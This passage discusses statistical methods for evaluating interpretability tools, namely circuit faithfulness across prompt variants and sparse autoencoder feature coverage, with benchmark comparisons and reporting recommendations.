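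Rai and colleagues, using a different method, also found that circuit scores for GPT-2 small depend on name order. On prompts where the right name comes second, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.85 and the circuit found on the other order scored 0.52. On prompts where the right name comes first, the two circuits scored 0.55 and 0.59, close enough to count as a transfer. Evaluators of IOI circuits should therefore report scores for the two name orders separately.

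A wording split also needs a baseline, because circuits can differ between samples of data even when the wording stays the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one for models that rate text. In one case, rewording the instruction left 74.9% of connections shared. Circuits from two halves of the same data, with the wording unchanged, shared 65% to 70%, so the rewording had no detectable effect. Renaming the labelled fields in the prompt lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points, and in the worst case it fell to about the level of two different rating tasks. Without the baseline, a reader might have taken the 25% of connections that weren't shared in the first case as evidence of a different mechanism.

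### Grouping prompts without labels

Name order is an obvious property to test on IOI prompts, but on most datasets nobody knows in advance which properties matter. Rai and colleagues propose a workflow called data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the prompts by how the model processes them before searching for circuits. Their version works as follows:

1. For each prompt, score how much every connection contributes to the model's answer. These are the prompt's attribution scores.
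2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only which connections are in it.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and sort the prompts into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.
5. Score every circuit on every test prompt, and check whether each circuit works only on prompts like those in its own group.

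When Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from different tasks, their method put prompts from only one task in each group, in all three models. It also did well on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction. For the IOI pairs, every prompt was in a group made up mostly of its own variant, and for entity binding 87% to 99% were, compared with about 50% for random groups. Four of the seven pairs clearly passed the fifth step, with different circuits covering different variants, and another passed it weakly. Random groups showed a boundary for two of the seven.

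For the other 129 pairs, attribution groups were not consistently better than random ones. The method can therefore find sharp differences in mechanism, but it is unreliable for partial differences, which seem to be more common.

Choosing the number of groups is also difficult. Rai and colleagues had to set it by hand for variants of one task, because their automatic rule typically found about ten groups when there were only two or three variants. An evaluator with unlabelled data doesn't know the right number, but can partly address this by trying several numbers and keeping only the group boundaries that appear each time.

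The groups also depend on how the researcher computes attribution. Li and Subramani compared two methods on the same prompts and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. A boundary that appears with only one method may come from the method rather than the model.

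Attribution can also be combined with meaning. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) groups a model's outputs by minimising

γ × (spread in meaning) + (1 − γ) × (spread in attribution),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. A low γ gives many small groups that share a computation, even if the texts have little in common. A high γ gives fewer groups of similar texts, which may combine different mechanisms. Neither setting is correct in general, so anyone who uses this approach should state γ and show how the groups change with it.

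Scoring each prompt by whichever of seven circuits does best on it can make the grouping look better than it is, because the best of seven scores tends to be high even if the groups are meaningless. Rai and colleagues therefore use this score only to check that the circuits cover the test prompts, and they compare it with the same score for random groups.

### Whether to study templates or redefine the task

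An earlier version of Franco and colleagues' paper, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, proposed making prompts rather than tasks the unit of analysis. In practice, Franco and colleagues keep the number of circuits manageable by representing each group of similar prompts with the circuit closest on average to all the others in the group. Explaining a single prompt also seems feasible for harder questions. *Query Circuits* reports that 1.3% of a model's connections recover about 60% of its performance on a question from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions.

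Wu and colleagues think that finding circuits for templates instead of tasks leaves the main problem unsolved. People can phrase a task in countless ways, so no collection of template circuits will be complete. Someone who edits a model through a circuit can't predict how the edit will affect an untested phrasing. In one of their examples, an intervention based on one prompt's circuit and meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones on another prompt.

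They suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that engage the same circuit, and they ask whether training could make models use one circuit for what people regard as one task. Sparse models, which have few nonzero weights, looked promising. As Wu and colleagues increased the sparsity, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may therefore mean only that each part of a sparse model is used for several tasks.

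Rai and colleagues also want the model's computation to set the boundaries of a circuit. But such a definition depends on the method and the level of detail. Grouping prompts by Li and Subramani's heads and blocks would put most prompts for a task together, while grouping them by neurons would put almost none together. The definition also makes it trivially true that a circuit explains its task, because any prompt the circuit fails to explain would belong to a different task.

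The right test for a circuit depends on what it is claimed to explain. If someone claims that it explains a task as people understand it, a good test is to leave some templates out when finding the circuit and then score it on those. A random split of the prompts is too easy, because every template will appear on both sides. If the claim covers only certain templates, the write-up should list them, and the circuit needs no wider test.

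### How many prompts a subgroup needs

Every split leaves fewer prompts in each part. Zhang and colleagues left out two of the benchmark's tasks because the models made only seven and five errors on the test sets. If a circuit had reproduced three of seven errors, the estimated share of errors reproduced would be 43%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 16% to 75%. With 200 errors and an estimate of 15%, the interval would run from 11% to 21%. At GPT-2 small's error rate on IOI, collecting 200 errors takes about 23,000 prompts.

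The circuit needs to be run on only some of those prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 prompts but evaluated the circuits on the 884 it got wrong and a sample of 10,000 it got right. They weighted the sample to represent all the prompts the model got right.

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new test sets at random from the existing prompts, with repeats allowed, and records how much the score varies. This can fail in small subgroups. If a circuit reproduces all five of a model's errors, every bootstrap sample also scores 100%, so the interval has no width, even though the exact one-sided 95% lower limit is 55%. Exact or Wilson intervals are safer for agreement scores based on few prompts.

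A bootstrap over test prompts also treats the circuit as fixed. Wu and colleagues showed that repeating the search on a new sample of prompts from the same template can return a noticeably different circuit. They propose a scoring method that reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. To include the variation in the interval, the evaluator has to run the search on several samples of prompts and score each resulting circuit.

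Testing many subgroups makes it more likely that one will look bad by chance. Suppose a circuit agrees with the model 90% of the time on every kind of prompt, and the evaluator tests 20 subgroups of 50 prompts each. In the worst of the 20, the circuit will typically agree with the model only about 82% of the time. A subgroup that stood out only for its low score therefore needs retesting on new prompts, as do patterns found among the worst cases.

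## Judging coverage when the true features are unknown

Without a list of a real model's features, evaluators have to rely on substitutes, each of which can reveal only certain problems:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for labelled concepts | A known concept with no good latent | Concepts that nobody labelled |
| Recall on each instance of a concept | Instances on which a good-looking latent doesn't fire | Concepts that nobody labelled |
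| SAEs with random parts | Scores that an SAE can reach without learning features | Which features are missing |
| Agreement between training runs | Latents that depend on the random seed | Features that every run misses |

### Probing for labelled concepts

The most direct substitute for the true features is a list of concepts that people can label, such as whether a text is in French or whether a biography describes a nurse. For each concept, the evaluator collects texts with and without it, picks the k latents that best separate the two groups, and trains a linear classifier on those latents alone. With k = 1, high accuracy means a single latent tracks the concept.

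SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, includes two versions of this method. The original uses five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113. If an SAE had no good latent for 20% of concepts, and each dataset tested one randomly chosen concept, the original would have a 33% chance of including none of the missing concepts, and sae-probes would have almost no chance. If the SAE lacked only 2% of concepts, the chances would be 90% for the original and 10% for sae-probes.

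An average over 113 concepts can hide the ones an SAE misses. Chanin measured a mean accuracy of 0.763 using one latent per concept on an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public set that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. If guessing scores 0.5, an SAE with perfect latents for 59 concepts and useless ones for the other 54 would have nearly the same mean (0.761). So would an SAE with 113 mediocre latents. Evaluators should report each concept separately or plot a coverage curve with accuracy as the threshold.

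As with the chess concepts, each concept here also needs a supervised probe on the full activations as a control, because the SAE shouldn't be penalized for missing a concept that the model doesn't represent.

The choice of k, the number of latents the classifier uses, matters too. On synthetic data with known features, Chanin found that accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sixteen latents can identify a concept together even when none of them matches it alone. With one latent, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with MCC for features that the SAE was wide enough to learn. For features beyond its width, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be. A coverage test should therefore use one latent, and a larger k can then check whether several latents together still carry the information. Even with one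 latent, the test is lenient, because the classifier can set its own threshold for a latent that fires too often.

### Gaps inside a single concept

A latent can seem to track a concept and still fail to fire on some instances of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the task of identifying a word's first letter, where the correct answer is always known. They used Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

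In one SAE, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of them but not on "short", although a probe for the first letter S classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fired on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as latent 6510 does.

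To check that the model used this information, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time. Ablating latent 1085, the "short" latent, had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the latent's direction along the S probe. The "short" latent had supplied the first-letter information in place of the general S latent. They call this feature absorption.

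Sparsity encourages a single latent to combine features that occur together. Suppose the word "short" activates two orthogonal features, "starts with S" and "short", each with a strength of 1. Two separate latents would both have to fire, for a total strength of 2. One latent pointing midway between the features can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single latent has a lower total strength and so a lower sparsity penalty.

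Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed one feature, which fired on 5% of activations, so that it occurred only with a parent feature that fired on 25%. The parent's latent stopped firing when the child was present, so its recall fell to 20/25, or 80%. Its precision was perfect, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its direction still matched the parent, so its best-match cosine was 1.0. The child's latent pointed midway between the two features, so its cosine with the child was 0.71. An evaluator who looked only at cosines would count the parent as fully recovered and see a problem only with the child.

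Absorption makes coverage uneven within one feature. A recall of 80% could mean that a latent misses a random fifth of all occurrences, or every occurrence of certain words. The second case is worse for an auditor, because a latent that seems to detect deception might miss every instance of one kind of deception, and its best-known examples would not show this.

The absorption rate measures how often this happens:

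1. Find the latents for a letter, adding another only if it raises the F1 of a classifier by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each token, use ablation to find the latent that matters most for naming the letter.
4. Count an absorption if that latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.0.
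5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary can therefore capture rarer features while missing more instances of the general ones.

They think their rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has moved the letter information to another position in the text. *Tree SAE* (2026) reuses the test and treats a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. Anyone who applies such a cutoff should report how many letters fail it, since a letter with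 no usable latent could otherwise drop out of the average.

When a concept's instances are easy to list, measuring recall on each instance is a simpler check. It needs no ablation, works at any layer, and would show that the S latent never fires on "short".

### What an SAE with random parts can score

An evaluator also needs to know what a concept test would show if the SAE had learned little. For this purpose, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language-model activations with some parts fixed at random values:

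- The frozen decoder keeps random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder directions, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The frozen SAEs scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. In probing with one latent, the frozen SAEs scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. On this test, the frozen SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

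Each comparison uses the frozen variant that did best on that test, and no variant did well on every test. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
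| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models and several layers. Training therefore improves these scores, but so little that a good score is only weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features.

For probing, a frozen encoder is a stricter baseline than a frozen decoder, because probing uses only the latents' activations and a latent can still learn to fire on a concept when the decoder is frozen. The SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.138 above guessing, compared with 0.221 for the trained SAE, so random encoder directions were enough to get 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. An evaluator should run this baseline on each labelled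 concept and count a concept as found only if the trained SAE clearly beats it.

With a soft-frozen decoder, the SAE could still have learned rough versions of many features. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. With 73,728 starting directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best achievable cosine with a typical feature is about 0.67. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine with the start to 0.95, which lowers the best achievable cosine with a typical feature to about 0.40, probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Most of the performance evidently doesn't require directions close to the features.

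### Noise and reversals in SAEBench

Small differences on these tests may also be noise. In a May 2026 audit, Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The last column shows how far apart the scores from two single runs must be to differ significantly at the 95% level.

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
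|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The suite with 113 datasets was the most reliable test in the audit. But these figures describe averages, and scores for single concepts are noisier. If the datasets are independent and equally noisy, a standard deviation of 0.001 for the average of 113 implies about 0.011 for each dataset. Two runs would have to differ by about 0.04 on one concept for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. For the five-dataset suite, they would have to differ by about 0.08. Anyone reporting every concept separately should therefore repeat the test several times.

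A more basic problem with two of the tests is that their scores can get worse as an SAE trains. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, trained on data in which, for example, every doctor is male. It then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether the classifier for that class degrades more than the others.

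Chanin tracked four SAEs over 1.5 billion training tokens. With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP scores both declined during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With the usual setting of ten latents, SCR still declined for two of the four SAEs. On synthetic data, SCR with ten latents ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above an oracle with perfect latents. TPP with ten latents was essentially uncorrelated with MCC. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests, and the evidence supports this.

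A rising, repeatable score would not show coverage either. The probing tests passed most of Chanin's checks, but they cover only the concepts in their datasets.

### Agreement between training runs

Comparing training runs requires no list of concepts. If two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents, each may have missed something the other found. Song and colleagues measure agreement with pairwise MCC (PW-MCC), which compares two learned dictionaries with each other instead of comparing one with the true features.

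The reported score for TopK SAEs is about 0.80 (0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B). These are best cases, because each design's score comes from the sparsity setting with the highest agreement. The older ReLU design, which uses a sparsity penalty, scored 0.47 and 0.57.

The average again hides differences among the pairs. Song and colleagues grouped the paired TopK latents from Pythia-160M by cosine similarity. For 20 pairs from each group, they had a language model explain each latent and rate how similar the two explanations were.

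| Cosine between paired latents | Pairs | Share of pairs | Similarity of explanations (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 0.2% | 1.7 |
| 0.11 to 0.19 | 311 | 1.9% | 2.2 |
| 0.19 to 0.34 | 975 | 6.0% | 3.3 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 8.7% | 4.1 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 83.3% | 8.3 |

The pairs in the last row must have an average cosine of about 0.9 for the overall average to be 0.82. Most latents therefore match more closely than the overall average, while about a sixth have no close counterpart. Judging by their explanations, weakly matched latents also usually respond to different things. However, the last row covers a very wide range of cosines, and 0.6 would be far too low for purposes such as ablating a feature.

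Agreement also depends on how often a latent fires. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent group. For latents that fired between 2.4 and 54 times per million tokens, the average was 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.30, which is large enough to suggest a mixture of close matches and failures.

Paulo and Belrose found less agreement, partly because they required both the encoder and the decoder directions to match. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents met this requirement, compared with 42% in their smaller Pythia experiment. They also found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, the opposite of Song and colleagues' result. The two experiments differ in their matching rules, the models they compared designs on, and how they chose the sparsity settings, so the ranking of designs by agreement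 is still unsettled.

Similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million tokens. Most other scores moved irregularly, and the smaller training sets sometimes came out ahead. The share of latents that closely matched the reference rose much more steadily:

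| Training tokens | BatchTopK, closely matched | ReLU, closely matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These results are for Gemma-2-2B, and a close match requires a cosine of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. The benchmarks did detect some differences. In one ReLU configuration, probing accuracy with one latent rose from 0.756 at 5 million tokens to 0.805 at 500 million, more than the noise Chanin measured. Two full-size runs with different seeds wouldn't match perfectly either, so not all of the mismatch comes from using less data. But in two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. With independent starts, matches would probably be even rarer.

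### Why agreement is not coverage

Two SAEs can disagree without either having missed something, because they can find the same region of activation space and divide it differently, as the synthetic experiment with features in a plane showed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable latents, which reappear in nearly every run, and unstable ones, which almost never do, on GPT-2. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Explanations of the unstable latents also tended to be more superficial, with 39% mentioning substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents.

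This makes the disagreement less worrying for typical text. But both measures of damage are averages over tokens, so they give little weight to rare features, and unstable latents fired less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). A latent that fires on a rare but dangerous kind of request could be unstable and have almost no effect on either average.

Perfect agreement wouldn't prove good coverage either. Two SAEs that learned exactly the 4,000 most common features would have a PW-MCC of 1.0, however many rarer features they lacked. Song and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of 0.60 in a synthetic test with only 80 latents for 800 features. They warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that SAEs consistently recover only some of the features.

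A designer can raise agreement between runs without finding any new features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones and tuned it briefly. The new SAE was more stable and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But choosing reproducible latents favours common features, so it could leave out rare ones that some of the original runs had found.

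### Features that nobody listed

If an SAE has a good latent for 100 of the 113 concepts on a labelled list, its coverage of that list is 88%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 81% to 93%. The interval applies only to concepts chosen in the same way. People tend to list concepts they have thought of and can find examples for, and these are probably more common than those they leave out. Since SAEs miss rare features more often, coverage of all the model's features is probably lower than 88%, but we can't tell from the list how much lower.

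One might hope to estimate the total from the overlap between runs. Ecologists do something similar when they catch and mark some animals, release them and catch a second sample. If the samples contain n₁ and n₂ animals and m appear in both, the estimated population is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

Paulo and Belrose found a 42% overlap between two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, which gives an estimate of 32,768 / 0.42, or about 78,000 features. But they trained seven more SAEs, and about 35% of the latents in each of the nine had no match in any of the others. Those unmatched latents alone add up to about 103,000, more than the estimated total.

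The formula underestimates the number of features because it assumes that every feature is equally likely to turn up in a run, while SAEs find common features nearly every time and usually miss rare ones. Counting every unmatched latent as a separate feature gives too high a number, because some of these latents only divide the same region differently. A feature that no run learns has no effect on the overlap, so neither method can count the features that all the SAEs missed.

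## Comparing two methods and writing up the result

Suppose two SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, are tested on 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, and both have a mean best-match cosine of 0.64. Random directions would score about 0.14. One SAE, which we'll call the split SAE, scores 0.96 on 600 features and 0.16 on the other 400. The other, the even SAE, scores 0.84 on 200 features, 0.64 on 600 and 0.44 on 200.

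| Threshold | Split SAE, coverage | Even SAE, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0% |

The coverage curves cross at a threshold of 0.64. The even SAE covers more below that threshold, and the split SAE covers more above it. The means are equal because the two areas between the curves are both 0.152.

### Pairing the scores feature by feature

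The curves don't show whether the SAEs find the same features. For that, the evaluator has to line up the two scores for each feature:

| | Even SAE: 0.84 | Even SAE: 0.64 | Even SAE: 0.44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split SAE: 0.96 | 80 | 370 | 150 | 600 |
| Split SAE: 0.16 | 120 | 230 | 50 | 400 |

The mean difference is zero, but the SAEs' scores are far apart on most features, with a mean absolute difference of 0.41. The split SAE scores higher on 600 features, by 0.12 to 0.52, and the even SAE scores higher on 400, by 0.28 to 0.68.

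At a threshold of 0.8, both SAEs find 80 features, only the split SAE finds 520, only the even SAE finds 120, and both miss 280. Together they cover 72% of the features, 12 percentage points more than the split SAE alone. If their misses were unrelated, we would expect both to miss 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the features. They both miss only 28%, so the even SAE is slightly better at finding features the split SAE misses than we would expect by chance.

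Measuring the gain from using both SAEs requires a control, because two SAEs have twice as many latents as one. Adding a second split SAE trained with another seed might help just as much. The 72% also applies only if the user can tell which SAE to trust for each feature. Without a list of true features, the user would have to inspect candidates from both.

The uncertainty of the coverage difference depends on the features where the SAEs disagree. If b features are found only by the first SAE and c only by the second, out of n in all,

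difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 520 and c = 120, the difference is 40 points and the standard error is 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 36 to 44 points. Like the intervals for frequency bands, this one leaves out training noise, so both SAEs also need to be trained with several seeds.

The better SAE depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | What matters | Better choice |
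|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature by ablating its latent | Coverage at 0.95 | Split (60% against 0%) |
| Making a shortlist of latents to inspect | Coverage at 0.8 | Split (60% against 20%), or both (72%) |
| Having at least a rough direction for every feature | Lowest score | Even (0.44 against 0.16) |
| Claiming a complete list of features | Share missed | Neither |

### Performance profiles and interquartile means

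Reinforcement-learning researchers have the same problem, but with scores for games instead of features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend plotting a performance profile, which shows the share of scores above each possible value. This is a coverage curve with a confidence band, and it comes from benchmarking optimisation software. On 55 Atari games, the profiles of two well-known algorithms, IQN and Rainbow, cross at about twice human level. IQN looks better above that point and Rainbow looks better below it.

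Like any coverage curve, a profile doesn't show which items score badly. It also pools training runs, so a coverage of 50% could mean that every run finds the same half of the features or that each feature appears in half of the runs. An auditor who can do several runs would much prefer the second case, because combining the runs would find more of the features.

The confidence band for SAEs should come from resampling whole runs, because one SAE run produces the scores for all features. Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs separately for each game, which makes sense when each game has its own trained agent.

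To summarize scores in a single number, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They wanted to limit the effect of outliers, since two algorithms scored more than 50 times human level on one game. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median when there are few runs.

In the invented example, the interquartile mean is 0.72 for the split SAE and 0.64 for the even one. But if the split SAE had missed 250 features instead of 400, its interquartile mean would have been 0.96, the same as if it had missed none, because all the misses would have been in the discarded bottom quarter. The interquartile mean is a poor choice for SAE recovery because it can hide misses this way, and because a cosine can't exceed 1, so there are no huge scores to guard against. It makes more sense for per-prompt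 faithfulness ratios, which have extreme outliers, as long as the report also gives the gaps between circuit and model.

Another of their measures, the optimality gap, is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. For cosines, a target of 1 makes the gap one minus the mean, so it adds no information. With a target of 0.8, the gap is 0.26 for the split SAE and 0.17 for the even one, so the even SAE does better, although the interquartile mean ranks it second. Agarwal and colleagues saw similar reversals on Atari, where recent algorithms had better typical scores but seemed to do worse on the games they played below human level. For circuits, the optimality gap is also flawed because a ratio of 300% counts as perfect.

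They also report the probability of improvement, the chance that one method beats another on a random task, which is 60% for the split SAE. This measure ignores the size of each win, but it can expose an overstated claim. One algorithm's paper presented it as better than a rival, but it had only a 40–50% chance of beating that rival.

### Worst groups and hidden strata

Robustness researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among several predefined groups. Using the same measure for coverage can reverse a ranking, even at a fixed threshold. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 features are common and 300 are rare. At a threshold of 0.8, the split SAE finds 560 of the common features and 40 of the rare ones, while the even SAE finds 140 and 60. The split SAE has higher overall coverage (60% against 20%) but lower worst-group coverage (13% against 20%).

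| | Split SAE | Even SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Common features found | 80% | 20% |
| Rare features found | 13% | 20% |
| Worst group | 13% | 20% |

The even SAE scores higher on the worst group, although neither SAE would satisfy an auditor looking for rare features. Its lead is also uncertain. If both SAEs find five of the same rare features, the difference is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 13.

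Medical imaging shows why the choice of groups matters. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Untreated patients made up only 20% of the positive cases, and the dataset had no label for them.

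Hidden stratification is the name for such unlabelled subsets. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for them:

- An expert lists and labels the subsets in advance. This revealed that a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% caught only 90.0% of subtle fractures, but it can't reveal a subset that the expert didn't think of.
- An expert reads through the model's errors and looks for a pattern, which is how the drains came to light. Rare subsets are easy to overlook this way.
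- An algorithm clusters the cases, and a person inspects the clusters with high error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On a set of bone X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subsets.

Worst-group accuracy therefore covers only the groups that someone has defined. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same point about GroupDRO, the standard method for training a model to do well on its worst group, because it requires the groups to be specified. Clustering can also miss groups. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), networks learn during training to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the task, so a subset defined by such variation may not form a cluster in the network's representation. Clustering by an SAE's latents would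 have a similar limit, because the latents may barely reflect a feature that the SAE misses.

### Releasing the score for every item

A reader with the separate scores can compute any of these measures. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to publish the result for every test instance. They describe a system that identified the sex of faces with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They also cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

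Burnell and colleagues suggest that researchers hold back results partly because others might find flaws in their systems or publish further analyses before they do. They propose making the release of results a condition of funding or publication, and giving datasets of results an identifier that others can cite.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) tests whether such releases are practical. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items in a common format. The format keeps the original item separate from the exact input the model received, so readers can tell whether two scores came from the same test conditions.

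Interpretability results are small by comparison. The two SAEs with five seeds each would produce 10,000 cosines. A useful file would have one row per feature and seed, with the feature's frequency and group, its score and the index of the best-matching latent. For a circuit, each row should give the prompt, the corrupted prompt, the template and the raw scores of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit. Readers could then compute the ratio of means, the mean of ratios or the absolute gaps.

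The file still covers only the tested items, and if the authors release only their best run, readers can't see the training noise either.

### How current benchmarks combine their scores

*MIB*, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, gives each circuit-finding method a separate score for every combination of task and model. Each score averages faithfulness over prompts and then over circuit sizes:

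CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the model's connections, from 0 to 1. CPR measures how well the circuits do the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far they are from the full model, and 0 is best. The absolute value in CMD stops errors at different circuit sizes from cancelling, but errors on different prompts can still cancel before that step.

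The average over sizes can also hide a failure. Circuits with more than 50% of the connections make up half of the integral's range, while those with less than 5% make up a twentieth. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 5% and matched the model exactly from 10% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.07. That looks excellent next to the score of about 0.74 for random circuits, even though every circuit small enough to be useful as an explanation would have failed. Anyone who wants a small circuit should look at f(k) at small sizes.

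*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports new entries to this benchmark. Nikankin and colleagues' entry discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. It has CMD scores for nine of the 11 combinations. Eight are 0.08 or lower, but the score for multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 is 0.45. On the same nine combinations, the worst score for EAP-IG with integration over the inputs, one of the strongest existing methods, is 0.14.

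| CMD over nine combinations (lower is better) | New entry | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Worst | 0.45 | 0.14 |

That one result, from a test set of 50 prompts, gives the new entry a worse mean despite its better median. Scores for each prompt would show whether the circuits fail on all 50 or only some. Arad and colleagues call for more fine-grained comparisons. Some entries also leave cells blank, covering only three of the 11 combinations, so an average over the available cells would compare methods on different tasks.

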